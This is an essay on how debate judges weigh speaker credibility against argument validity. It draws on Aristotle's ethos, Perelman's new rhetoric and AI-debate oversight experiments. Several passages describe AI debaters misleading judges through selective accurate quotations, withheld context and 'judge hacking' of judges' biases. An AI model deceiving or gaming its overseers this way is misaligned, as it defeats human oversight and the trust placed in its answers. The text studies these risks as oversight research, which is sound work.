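# Speaker Credibility and Argument Validity in the Judging of Debates

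## Credibility, validity and what a debate judge has to decide

A debate judge listens to two speakers who disagree and decides which of them is right. The judge can check some of what they say, such as whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it, but otherwise has to rely on how knowledgeable and honest the speakers seem. Aristotle called persuasion through the character a speaker appears to have "ethos", and in the twentieth century Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca made the relation between a speaker and a speech one of the subjects of their "new rhetoric". Since 2018, AI researchers have also taken a practical interest in this subject, proposing that two AI systems debate in front of a human or a weaker AI system and that the judge's verdict be used to train them. If the judge relies on how knowledgeable a debater seems, the training will reward debaters for seeming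 knowledgeable.

### A dispute about cash reserves

Two debaters disagree about whether a company's cash reserves fell in 2023. Debater A says they did, and Debater B says they did not. Both debaters can see the company's accounts, but the judge cannot.

A opens with an inference: the reserves stood at 40 million dollars at the start of the year and at 31 million at the end, so they fell. The judge can check that step without any accounts, because 31 is less than 40.

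The judge, however, has only A's word for the closing figure of 31 million, and B contradicts it. B agrees that the year opened at 40 million but says it closed at 44 million.

A then quotes a sentence from the annual report, "Cash at bank declined to 31 million", and the debate software checks the quotation against the document and marks it as genuine. The judge now knows that the sentence is in the report, but not what follows it. Suppose that, according to the next line, the company moved 13 million into short-term deposits during the year and counts those deposits among its reserves. In that case B is right that the reserves rose to 44 million, and A has misled the judge with an accurate quotation.

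Experimenters do use software of this kind. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave their debaters a tool that marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched the source text and unverified otherwise. They told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, highlighted certified quotations in yellow and capped them at 250 characters a turn, so two debaters together could show the judge at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The judge sees only a few genuine excerpts from the source text, all chosen by debaters with a stake in the outcome.

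A debater who cannot misreport evidence can still mislead by choosing which evidence to show. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which first proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method, describes an experiment in which two programs disputed which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which could not see the rest of the image. Neither player could misreport a pixel. When the players revealed six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. It was particularly easy for the liar to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let the players reveal only pixels belonging to the pen stroke. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink,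 but the rules forbade it. B would be in the same position if the software let A quote the annual report but did not let B quote the next line.

### Validity, soundness, credibility and testimony

An argument has *validity* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It has *soundness* when it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, anything golden can travel through time, and therefore every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid but unsound. A's argument about the reserves is valid too, but if the company really closed the year with 44 million, it is also unsound.

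According to the same entry, a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a judge who catches a mistake cannot infer that the conclusion is false. If A had made an arithmetic mistake, the judge would have learned that A's argument fails to show that the reserves fell, but not that they rose.

*Credibility* is the degree to which a judge believes a speaker is competent and honest, so a fraud can have a lot of it and an expert very little. A speaker can also have one of these qualities without the other. A debater who has read the accounts and lies about them is competent but dishonest, while one who misreads them in good faith is honest but no more useful to the judge.

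*Testimony* is an assertion that listeners are asked to believe because of who makes it. The closing figure of 31 million is testimony in this sense, but A's arithmetic is not, since it would be just as good coming from B or from a child. Philosophers disagree about how much more the word should require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports that C. A. J. Coady held that a speaker testifies only if the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state the thing truly, while Elizabeth Fricker put no restriction on the subject or on what the speaker knows about it. Fricker's wider sense is more convenient for debates, because a judge who cannot see the accounts usually cannot tell whether a debater meets Coady's condition, and under that condition could not say whether the debater had testified.

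An *unverified claim* is a statement the judge has not checked and accepts, if at all, on the speaker's word. Whether a claim is unverified therefore depends on the judge. "The reserves closed at 31 million" is unverified for the judge in the example, but would not be for a judge who had checked the accounts. According to an older edition of the Stanford entry, Plato and Locke both ranked testimony below other sources of belief because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the reliability of whoever makes it.

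### Whom the judge relies on

The judge in the accounts dispute has to both follow the logic and trust the speaker. Checking A's inference establishes only that *if* the reserves went from 40 million to 31 million, they fell. To reach a verdict, the judge must also accept the two figures without having checked either.

Irving and colleagues give an extreme case. They imagine two AI systems, Alice and Bob, arguing over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The argument narrows to one small step: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the free functor is unique. Alice accepts the three premises and denies the conclusion. A judge with no idea what a functor is can still see that Alice must be wrong. But the judge cannot verify the premises,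 and relies on them because both debaters accept them. Irving and colleagues expected the passage to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw the opponent fails to point out.

Agreement between opponents is some evidence that a claim is true. B accepts that the year opened at 40 million, although a lower figure would have helped B's case, so the judge has better reason to believe the 40 than the 31. The judge is still relying on B to be alert and self-interested enough to dispute a wrong figure.

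Once the software has confirmed the quotation, the judge no longer has to trust A that the sentence exists, provided the software works. The judge still relies on the company's accountants for the sentence's truth, since an annual report is the company's own testimony about itself. The judge also relies on A to represent the surrounding page fairly, or on B to object if A doesn't.

Trusting a speaker can also involve reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes how a hearer might argue from a speaker's word to the fact. A judge might reason as follows: A is telling me that the reserves closed at 31 million; A, or people like A, have generally been reliable about such things; so A is probably reliable this time; so the reserves closed at 31 million. This argument is not valid, because A could have an excellent record and still be wrong today, but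 the judge can check its premise about A's record. Often the judge will find no record, or one that concerns a subject other than company accounts.

The encyclopedia also notes that one belief can have several bases at once, part testimony and part perception or inference. A judge's verdict nearly always does. It is therefore useful to ask which steps the judge checked and whose word the judge took for the rest. A judge may check nine out of ten steps carefully but accept the one the verdict depends on from whichever speaker sounds more confident.

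### AI debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate what the systems produce, but this fails when the work is too complicated for people to rate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help the raters. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. These debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing.

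The verdict then becomes a training signal, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's research, gives a simple example in which the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, so debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. After training, the developers can ask the system for its answer without holding a debate.

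Training needs a great many verdicts, and human judges are expensive. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict what human judges would decide and letting it settle most debates. Later experiments often replace the human judge with a language model, an AI text system that reads the transcript and picks an answer. The hope in both cases is that the opponent will discourage false claims, since a debater has less to gain from a claim they know a rival will expose. But debaters may instead learn to win by exploiting the judge's biases, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

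To test any of this, experimenters need debaters who know more or reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed using extra knowledge as a substitute for superior intelligence. In this set-up, called *information asymmetry*, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, as with the company's accounts. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, used science-fiction stories as the source. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps little, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Carro and colleagues instead used two copies of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debaters, with no hidden text, and chose weaker models and people without expertise in the subject as judges.

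The choice affects what credibility can mean. A judge who knows that both debaters have access to the story can assume that both are in a position to know the answer, and mainly has to assess their honesty. Without a shared source, the judge also has to assess their competence.

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but nobody opposes it. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on human ratings of its outputs. They warn that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. In the accounts example, under consultancy, A would show the judge the quotation and there would be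 no B to mention the deposits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

### What judges do, what they ought to do, and what the rules lead them to do

Figures like these describe what judges do, which can differ from one sort of judge to another. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but brought most of their language-model judges no comparable gain. An accuracy figure also does not show how the judges reached their decisions. A judge who sides with whichever debater sounds surer can, with luck, score the same as one who worked through the evidence.

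Deciding what judges ought to do takes argument, and counting verdicts will not settle it. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable or may believe what people say until there is evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those who hold the first view reductionists and those who hold the second non-reductionists. The two views differ less in a debate, since an opponent's flat denial of the closing figure is arguably evidence against it. Bowman's standard for judges is stricter than either group would apply to ordinary conversation. He wants the judge to understand why an answer is correct without deferring much to the model. He allows that a judge might find one debater much better and still put down 50–50 because that debater had not made a complete case.

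Rules are a separate matter again, because they can pull a judge away from either standard. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to go on for another round. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. The second term puts a price on checking, which Michael and colleagues did on purpose, since in an endless debate the debaters would end up showing the judge the whole story. The effect is easy to work out. A judge who is 99.5% sure expects to lose about 0.045 points by stopping at once, while another round costs 0.05. That judge does best to stop, even if the next round would settle the matter beyond doubt and the last premise is still unchecked.

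Rules also affect how debaters behave. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, and they point out that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall. By that measure, a design could do badly even with a conscientious judge. If only A may quote the annual report, the most persuasive answer is that the reserves fell, and a judge who trusts only verified quotations is especially likely to accept it.

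## Ethos in Aristotle's Rhetoric

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle tried to explain in his *Rhetoric* what makes a speech persuasive. He mainly had two audiences in mind: the assembly, where citizens decided policy, and the large juries of ordinary citizens who decided lawsuits. Both had to choose between speakers who contradicted each other, without being able to check most of what they heard.

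In "Aristotle's Rhetoric" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), Christof Rapp explains that Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in any given case. A skilled speaker is like a doctor, who need not cure every patient but should overlook nothing that might help. Rapp adds that people can also use this ability to assess others' speeches. A judge can therefore read Aristotle's *Rhetoric* as a guide to why some speakers are easy to believe.

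### Three means of persuasion

Aristotle held that a speaker can persuade through character (*ethos*), through the listeners' emotions (*pathos*) or through argument (*logos*). Rapp thinks Aristotle probably chose these three because every speech involves a speaker, a listener and a subject. In the dispute about the company's cash reserves, debater A uses argument when comparing 40 million with 31 million. A would use emotion by making the judge angry at managers who had squandered the money, and character by seeming to understand accounts and to be unwilling to lie about them.

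Aristotle called all three means "technical", from *technē* (art or skill), because the speaker produces them by a method and in the speech itself. Laws, contracts, witnesses and oaths are "non-technical" because they already exist and the speaker can only use them. The company's annual report is also non-technical.

The central form of argument in the *Rhetoric* is the enthymeme, a deduction suited to a public speech. It starts from premises the audience already accepts and has few steps, because Aristotle did not expect a jury to follow a long chain of reasoning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some enthymemes rest on premises the audience accepts only because it finds the speaker credible. A's argument is one of these, since the judge has only A's word for the closing figure. Aristotle classifies character and argument as separate means of persuasion, but a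 speaker often needs character to supply a premise for the argument.

### Why character must come from the speech

Aristotle says that persuasion through character should come from what the speaker says, not from what people thought of the speaker beforehand. He counts a means of persuasion as technical only if the speaker can produce it by a method while giving the speech, so prior reputation falls outside the art. Rapp notes that even someone of outstanding virtue would have to come across as virtuous through the speech, which someone without any virtue could also do.

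The rule limits what a teacher of rhetoric has to teach. It does not imply that listeners forget what they know about a speaker, and Aristotle never claims they do.

In his next sentence, Aristotle rejects the view of earlier writers that a speaker's goodness adds nothing to persuasion, and says that character "may almost be called the most effective means of persuasion". ICAR's *Ethos*, an article from a French linguistics laboratory, treats this as a return to the character a speaker had before the speech. It cites a French translation by Ruelle in which persuasion must come from the speech and "not merely" from a prior leaning towards the speaker. On that reading, reputation may help but is not enough by itself. In W. Rhys Roberts's English translation, Aristotle means the goodness "revealed by the speaker", which a speech can reveal without any help from reputation. Roberts's version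 seems more natural, since Aristotle's previous sentence firmly excludes prior opinion.

Aristotle gives speakers little practical advice on how to seem credible. He spends only about fifteen lines on it and refers readers to his discussions of virtue and friendly feeling for the rest. ICAR is more specific about how listeners infer character from the way someone argues. A speaker who makes concessions may seem moderate or weak, one who makes none may seem upright or sectarian, and one who cites authorities may seem conservative or dogmatic. When B concedes that the reserves opened the year at 40 million, one judge may think B is fair, while another may conclude that B is losing.

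### Practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill

In the first chapter of Book II, Aristotle names three qualities that make a speaker credible: *phronesis* (practical wisdom or good sense), *aretē* (virtue) and *eunoia* (goodwill towards the listeners). He argues for the list by explaining why speakers say false things or give bad advice. Some lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion but are too dishonest to state it. Still others are sensible and decent but do not care enough about their listeners to give them the best advice they have.

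All three could occur in the accounts dispute. Suppose again that the company had moved money into short-term deposits and that B is right. If A read the accounts and did not realise that the deposits counted as reserves, A lacked practical wisdom. The judge would have reason to doubt A's reading of the rest of the accounts, but not to think that A was lying.

If A understood the deposits and announced a fall anyway, A lacked virtue. A's skill with accounts should not then reassure the judge, because it makes the deception harder to catch.

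A speaker can be competent and honest but lack goodwill. Suppose A says nothing false and has no wish to deceive, but does not care whether the judge gets the answer right. A reads out the sentence about cash at bank, notices the line about deposits underneath, and does not mention it. The judge might have been satisfied on both counts and still have missed the one fact that mattered. Aristotle was thinking of an adviser who keeps the best plan to himself, and a debater who is trying to win has an obvious motive to withhold information.

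Aristotle concludes that a speaker who seems to have all three qualities will necessarily win the listeners' trust. As Rapp puts it, if speakers display all three, nobody can rationally doubt that their suggestions are trustworthy. That seems too strong, for two reasons. First, a sensible, honest and well-disposed speaker can still be wrong because the evidence is bad. If the company's accountants had falsified the closing balance, A could report it in good faith and mislead the judge. Second, listeners see only the qualities that a speaker *seems* to have. ICAR observes that the word "appear" has always made rhetoric look suspicious, but that honest speakers have to worry about appearances too, since listeners may suspect them of acting.

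### Where exact knowledge is lacking

Aristotle claims that people believe fair-minded speakers (Roberts translates the word as "good men") more fully and more readily than others. He says this is generally true, whatever the subject, and completely true where exact knowledge is impossible and opinions are divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because listeners who have nothing else to decide by judge the speaker and extend that judgment to what the speaker recommends. On this account, the influence of character varies, and it is weakest when the proof is conclusive.

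Aristotle's examples of public questions include whether to invade a neighbour's territory and whether to build a border wall. Nobody could look up the answers to these, whereas both debaters can read the company's closing balance in the accounts and only the judge cannot. Aristotle's claim is about questions that do not admit of exact knowledge, so applying it to questions that a particular judge cannot check extends it. The extension is fairly small because he was also interested in lawsuits. A man accused of theft usually knows whether he stole the cloak, but the jurors still have to decide whether to believe him or his accuser.

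Aristotle also says that people believe fair-minded speakers more readily whatever the subject. If so, credibility should make some difference even where the judge could check the argument. For example, a judge might accept a trusted debater's mistake in subtraction.

Judges also cannot tell from their own confidence what has persuaded them. Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, cites Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some people hold mere opinions as firmly as others hold what they know. Either the arithmetic or A's manner may have made a judge certain that the reserves fell.

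### Appeals outside the matter at issue

Aristotle opens the *Rhetoric* by attacking earlier handbooks on speaking for neglecting argument and teaching people to speak "outside the subject", an expression from Athenian law. His examples are slander and arousing pity and anger. He compares working on a juror's feelings in this way to bending a ruler before using it. He says that a litigant's job is to show that something did or did not happen, and that well-governed states forbid speakers to stray from the subject.

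He also explains that courts suffer from this more than assemblies because citizens in an assembly are deciding their own affairs, and self-interest makes them insist on relevance. Jurors are deciding somebody else's affairs and may give in to one of the litigants without really judging. A debate judge with no money in the company is in much the same position as a juror.

One chapter later, Aristotle accepts emotion and character as means of persuasion that belong to the art. Scholars have debated for more than a century whether he contradicts himself, focusing mostly on emotion. Some early twentieth-century scholars attributed the two chapters to different authors or blamed a clumsy editor. Friedrich Solmsen assigned them to different stages of Aristotle's thought. Others suppose that the first chapter describes rhetoric in a well-ordered city and the second describes rhetoric under ordinary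 conditions. Rapp argues that Aristotle objected to writers who dealt *mostly* with emotion and taught ready-made formulas unrelated to the case. Jamie Dow similarly argues that Aristotle was objecting to set-piece tricks for manipulating feelings. Aristotle refers back to the first chapter in the second, apparently without noticing a problem, which favours these last two explanations over the theory of two authors.

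Aristotle does not list character among the things he condemns in the first chapter, but his complaint about straying from the subject would cover some uses of it. It would apply if A told the judge about a happy marriage and a record of giving to charity, which have nothing to do with cash reserves. If A instead explains clearly how the accounts treat deposits, and points out a figure that hurts A's own case, the judge learns something about A's competence and honesty without leaving the subject. Aristotle does not draw this distinction himself, but it fits his requirement that the speech itself establish the speaker's character, and it would make the two chapters consistent.

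ICAR reports a harsher view from modern critical theories of argument. On this view, a speaker who displays a fine character and one who attacks an opponent's character are both talking about the participants instead of the issue. An impression of character also contains no explicit claim that an opponent could refute. These critics therefore want the speaker's authority stated as an argument, such as "A is an accountant and says the balance was 31 million", which an opponent can dispute.

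### A reason for belief, or a substitute for one

Much of the disagreement about ethos depends on how one reads the Greek word *pistis*, which Aristotle uses for each of the three means of persuasion. Translators have often rendered it as "proof". Robert Bartlett prefers "modes of persuasion" in his translation, and a review of it, Law & Liberty's *Reason and Rhetoric*, agrees that "proof" misleads because it suggests a logically sound argument. On this reading, calling character a *pistis* means only that it leads people to believe.

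Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that *pistis* has a stronger meaning, "proper grounds for conviction". Part of his evidence comes from *On the Soul*, where Aristotle says that it is extremely difficult to reach any *pistis* about the soul. Aristotle must mean that it is difficult to find something that deserves belief, since people believe all sorts of things about the soul. Dow also reports finding no passage in the Athenian orators that conflicts with this sense of the word.

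Dow then sets out what a *pistis* has to do. It must consist of premises acceptable to the audience, and those premises must be related to the conclusion in such a way that someone who accepts them would be using good judgment in leaning towards it. He thinks that proofs from character have premises too, though he infers this in a footnote from the fact that the other two kinds do, and does not argue for it at length. Aristotle's discussion of the three qualities gives the inference some support, because it is easy to restate as an argument:

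1. Speakers mislead their listeners through lack of sense, lack of honesty or lack of goodwill.
2. This speaker shows no sign of lacking any of them.
3. So what this speaker says is probably true.

A judge who reasons like this has a reason for accepting the 31 million, although the reason concerns A and not the accounts.

A judge who has such a reason can still be fooled. Dow discusses a speaker who praises Helen for her compassion, citing her many visits to the sick in hospital, but knows that on several of them she was collecting debts. In Dow's view the audience still has proper grounds for conviction, because frequent visits to the sick are good evidence of compassion for anyone who doesn't know about the debts. By the same standard, a debater who merely imitates an accountant can give the judge a proper ground for trust. Dow acknowledges the worry that speakers can exploit false beliefs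 in this way. He replies that Aristotle was optimistic, believing that people are naturally inclined towards the truth and that true and better positions are generally easier to argue for.

Rapp gives character a more modest role. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that argument is the only means of persuasion that proves anything, because only argument connects a conclusion to premises. In the reading he favours, the art of rhetoric centres on argument, and character and emotion mostly help the audience accept the speaker's arguments. A's credibility would matter because it gets the judge to listen to the arithmetic and accept its premises.

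Rapp and Dow also disagree about a sentence in the first chapter, which Dow translates as "We are convinced most of all whenever we take something to have been demonstrated." Rapp takes Aristotle to mean that demonstration is the most effective way to make people believe something. But Aristotle says in the next chapter that character is almost the most effective means, and he uses the same Greek superlative, *kyriōtatos*, for both character and the enthymeme. Dow therefore takes the sentence to be about the quality of the grounds, meaning that people regard their convictions as most secure when they think they have seen a demonstration. If Dow is right, character may win over more listeners than argument does while giving them weaker grounds, and Aristotle does not contradict himself.

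In Roberts's translation, Aristotle says that the three qualities lead us to believe a thing "apart from any proof of it", which is awkward for every interpreter because it seems to put character in the place of a reason. But the Greek word is *apodeixeis*, "demonstrations", and a reason can fall short of a demonstration. The phrase still causes Dow some trouble, because he relies on Aristotle's statement that every *pistis* is "a demonstration of a kind", and ethos is a *pistis* that works apart from demonstrations. He can answer that "of a kind" covers looser cases. On balance, the text supports treating ethos as an indirect and fallible reason, which is weaker than an argument about the matter itself and becomes a substitute for one when a judge could have checked and did not.

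### Reputation in Isocrates, Cicero and Quintilian

Other ancient teachers also looked for character outside the speech, in the speaker's life and reputation. Isocrates, an older contemporary of Aristotle who ran a rival school in Athens, argued in the *Antidosis* that anyone who wants to persuade people should first earn a good name among them, because people find words more convincing from someone with a good reputation. Cicero, in *De Oratore*, counted a person's standing, achievements and reputation among the things that win a court's favour. He added that these are easier to embellish than to invent.

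Roman courts gave him a practical reason for this. Corradi (2024), in *The Role of Ethos in Legal Rhetoric*, points out that an Athenian defendant spoke for himself, while a patron spoke for a Roman client. The Roman court then considered the character of both, and a patron with a distinguished name could vouch for a client who had none. Corradi thinks the Romans took this too far. They translated *ethos* as *mores*, meaning manners or morals, and in her account the good morals of the parties and their advocates came to count for more than the facts of the case.

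Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, was one of those who used *mores* for *ethos*, and he adopted the definition of the orator as a good man skilled in speaking. In the *Institutio Oratoria*, he remarked that an advocate whom the court believes to be a good man seems less like a partisan and has almost the credibility of a witness. He also noticed effects that don't depend on the speaker's reputation. ICAR quotes his advice that old-fashioned words give a speech a certain majesty because they have the authority of age. Such words are an early example of an authority cue, a sign of standing that adds nothing to the argument.

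If A had audited companies for thirty years, Isocrates and Cicero would expect the judge to give that experience weight from the start. Aristotle would leave it out of the art of rhetoric and ask what A's speech shows. The two positions are compatible because Aristotle was defining what a speaker can produce by skill, while Isocrates and Cicero were describing everything a speaker brings into court. Modern writers often include both kinds of ethos. Ruth Amossy, whom ICAR quotes, calls the image an audience has of a speaker before the speech "preliminary ethos", and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca studied how judgments of a speaker and of a speech keep changing each other.

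Gilbert (2014), in *Rules Is Rules*, goes further and argues that people who argue with acquaintances draw first on their past dealings with them. He thinks attending only to the speech is nearly impossible, and also undesirable. Rob Ford, then mayor of Toronto, had often denied accusations and later admitted them, so Gilbert writes that it would have been foolish to take his next denial at face value. This is a fair objection to any judge who tries to ignore a speaker's known record. But a judge who knows nothing about the speakers has only the speech to go on, and Aristotle's narrower account fits that situation better.

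### Three expectations to test

Aristotle did no experiments, and he was writing about Greek citizens listening to speeches. We can still infer from his remarks three things to look for in debate judges, though he states none of them in this form.

**Credibility matters most where claims are hardest to check.** This prediction comes from Aristotle's claim that character has its full effect where exact knowledge is lacking. It assumes that a judge who cannot check a claim is in a similar position to a jury on a question that nobody can settle. An experimenter could test the prediction by keeping a speaker's apparent expertise the same and varying how easily the judge can verify the claims. The benefit of seeming expert should grow as verification gets harder, but it should not disappear when verification is easy, because Aristotle says that people believe fair-minded speakers more readily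 on every subject.

**An unknown speaker can build credibility within a speech.** Aristotle says that persuasion through character *should* come from the speech, which assumes that it can. If he is right, judges who know nothing about two debaters should still trust one more than the other, and that trust should change if a debater speaks differently, even when the evidence stays the same. Hiding the debaters' names and qualifications would then remove only part of character's influence.

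**Doubt about any one of the three qualities undoes the speaker's credibility.** This is the least secure of the three inferences. Aristotle says that a speaker who seems to have all the qualities will win trust, and that each failing is a separate cause of bad advice, but he does not quite say that one failing cancels the speaker's other qualities. If it does, a judge who suspects A of lying should not be reassured to learn that A is a brilliant accountant. If judges instead weigh a speaker's good points against the bad, A's brilliance should offset some of the suspicion.

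Gilbert's example of Mayor Ford gives reason to expect exceptions. According to Gilbert, most of the people who still supported Ford believed that he had lied about his private life, but they continued to trust him on the subject they cared about, which was saving taxpayers' money. An experimenter would therefore need to make the judge doubt the debater on the matter in dispute, for instance by revealing that A had misreported another figure from the same accounts.

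## Person and argument in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca

Aristotle listed a speaker's character and a speaker's arguments as separate means of persuasion. In *The New Rhetoric* (1969; French original 1958), Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca doubted that listeners can keep the two apart. They thought that people's opinion of a speaker affects what they make of the speech, and that the speech in turn changes their opinion of the speaker.

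Perelman taught logic and ethics in Brussels and had led Belgium's Jewish underground during the Second World War. Bolduc and Frank (2023), in *The Intellectual and Cultural Origins of Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's New Rhetoric Project*, explain that Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca wanted to know how people could still reason about values after the Holocaust, without absolutes to appeal to. The logical positivists, who dominated much of philosophy at the time, held that reasoning could not settle a disagreement about values. Perelman had once thought much the same. In his introduction to Perelman's *The Idea of Justice and the Problem of Argument* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart recalls that an early essay in the collection treated the choice of ultimate values as "utterly arbitrary". Hart thinks Perelman changed his mind mainly because he studied how people actually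 argue.

### Adherence

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca begin by contrasting argument with formal proof. In a formal system, a logician chooses the symbols, the axioms and the rules for deriving one line from another. Anyone can then check mechanically whether a line follows, and it makes no difference who wrote the proof or who is reading it. In the dispute about the company's cash reserves, debater A comes close to a formal proof when inferring from the figures of 40 million and 31 million that the reserves fell.

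People cannot settle most of what they argue about by calculation or experiment. Descartes proposed treating whatever was merely plausible as more or less false. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca objected that if reason had no authority outside calculation and experiment, people would have to settle everything else by instinct, suggestion or violence.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca held that people argue to create or strengthen an audience's *adherence* to a claim, or acceptance of it. Adherence comes in degrees. The judge might lean slightly towards believing that the reserves fell, or feel sure of it. They refused to assume that people accept claims in proportion to their probability, and advised studying truth and adherence separately before asking how the two are related. A confident delivery might take the judge from 60% to 90% sure that the reserves fell without making it more likely that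 they did.

### Persuading, convincing and the universal audience

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument *persuasive* if the speaker claims only that it holds for a particular audience, and *convincing* if the speaker expects it to win over every rational being. If A knows that the judge once lost money in a badly run company and says, "You know what managers like these do with cash," A is trying to persuade this particular judge. When A points out that 31 is less than 40, A expects everybody to agree.

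Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call the audience of all reasonable people the *universal audience*. No speaker ever faces this audience in person. Philosophers know that few people will read them, but they claim to address it because they think that anyone who understood their reasons would have to accept their conclusions. Its agreement is therefore a matter "of right", which means that it consists in what people ought to accept, whether or not they do.

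Speakers have to imagine the universal audience from what they know of other people. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca admit that each person and culture will imagine it differently. A speaker can always dismiss someone who disagrees as stupid or abnormal, but this becomes ridiculous once the dissenters are numerous or clever enough. Scientists usually treat their fellow specialists as the universal audience, supposing that anyone with the same training and information would reach the same conclusions.

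The distinction helps show what is wrong with A's quotation about cash at bank. If the company counts its short-term deposits as reserves, A cannot honestly expect the quotation to convince an accountant who has read the next line. It can persuade only a judge who hasn't read that line. According to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, listeners can also apply the distinction themselves by imagining how other audiences would receive an argument. The judge could ask what an accountant would say, but would have to guess the answer.

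### How a claim and a speaker affect each other

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca use "act" to mean anything that people regard as coming from a person, including a deed, an outburst, an involuntary twitch or a judgment. A debater's claims are therefore acts. People form a picture of someone from that person's acts and expect it to stay fairly stable. They also know that people are free to change, although they tend to allow themselves more freedom to do so than they allow others.

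*Act-person interaction* is the thesis that judgments of a person and judgments of that person's acts alter each other. A bad claim lowers the speaker's standing. If the judge discovers that A misreported the opening balance, A's other figures become doubtful too, including those the judge cannot check. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca describe the person as a relay through which people pass from known acts to unknown ones. They quote Isocrates, who told a court that a man who had borne false witness would not hesitate to call false witnesses on his own behalf. Likewise, a good record makes a speaker's later claims more credible.

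A speaker's standing, in turn, lends weight to a claim and affects what listeners take it to mean. When an act is ambiguous, they guess at the intention behind it from what they already think of the person. Suppose A reads out the sentence about cash at bank and stops there. A judge who trusts A will assume that the rest of the page is irrelevant, while a judge who distrusts A will wonder what the next line contains.

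Judgments of a person and of that person's acts can reinforce each other. Perelman calls this the "snowball" interaction in "Act and Person in Argument", a 1951 article included in the 1963 collection. An act improves people's opinion of the person, and they then think more highly of the act or expect more of the person than the earlier acts would justify.

*The New Rhetoric* gives the extreme example of Michel Chasles, a French mathematician who presented the Academy with a collection of historical letters that turned out to be forgeries. Each time he answered an objection, he trusted his supplier more, and so the letters too. Critics then found that a letter supposedly by Pascal contained figures from the third edition of Newton's *Principia*, which appeared more than sixty years after Pascal's death. Chasles replied that a forger would have been too intelligent to make such a mistake.

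A debate judge could make the same mistake by reasoning that A is too careful to have overlooked the deposits, so the deposits must not count as reserves. The judge's good opinion of A comes entirely from A's speeches, and the judge is now using it to dismiss evidence against one of those speeches. B can point this out, but every disputed claim the judge has already accepted from A will have made B look less reliable.

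Perelman also gives judges a reason to be cautious about such impressions. He mentions Schopenhauer's view that people reveal themselves best in small things, because they know that others are watching the important ones. An act is weaker evidence of character if the person may have done it to make an impression. Debaters know throughout that the judge is watching, so a generous concession from B might be a sign of fairness or a tactic.

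### Argument from authority

An argument from authority cites what a person or group does or thinks as proof of a claim. Locke complained that people who back their opinions with great names treat disagreement as impudence. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto considered such arguments a way of making irrational beliefs look logical.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca concede that authority has no legitimate place where a question is simply one of truth or falsehood. They defend appeals to authority mainly with the example of law, where judges who follow precedent are concerned with justice and social peace as well as truth, and could not maintain a legal tradition without citing earlier decisions. This defence gives A little support, since whether the reserves fell is a question of fact. It also leaves open what a debate judge should do when unable to check the answer. Philosophers have proposed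 tests for when an expert's word deserves belief, but Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca were more interested in how people use authority and argue about it.

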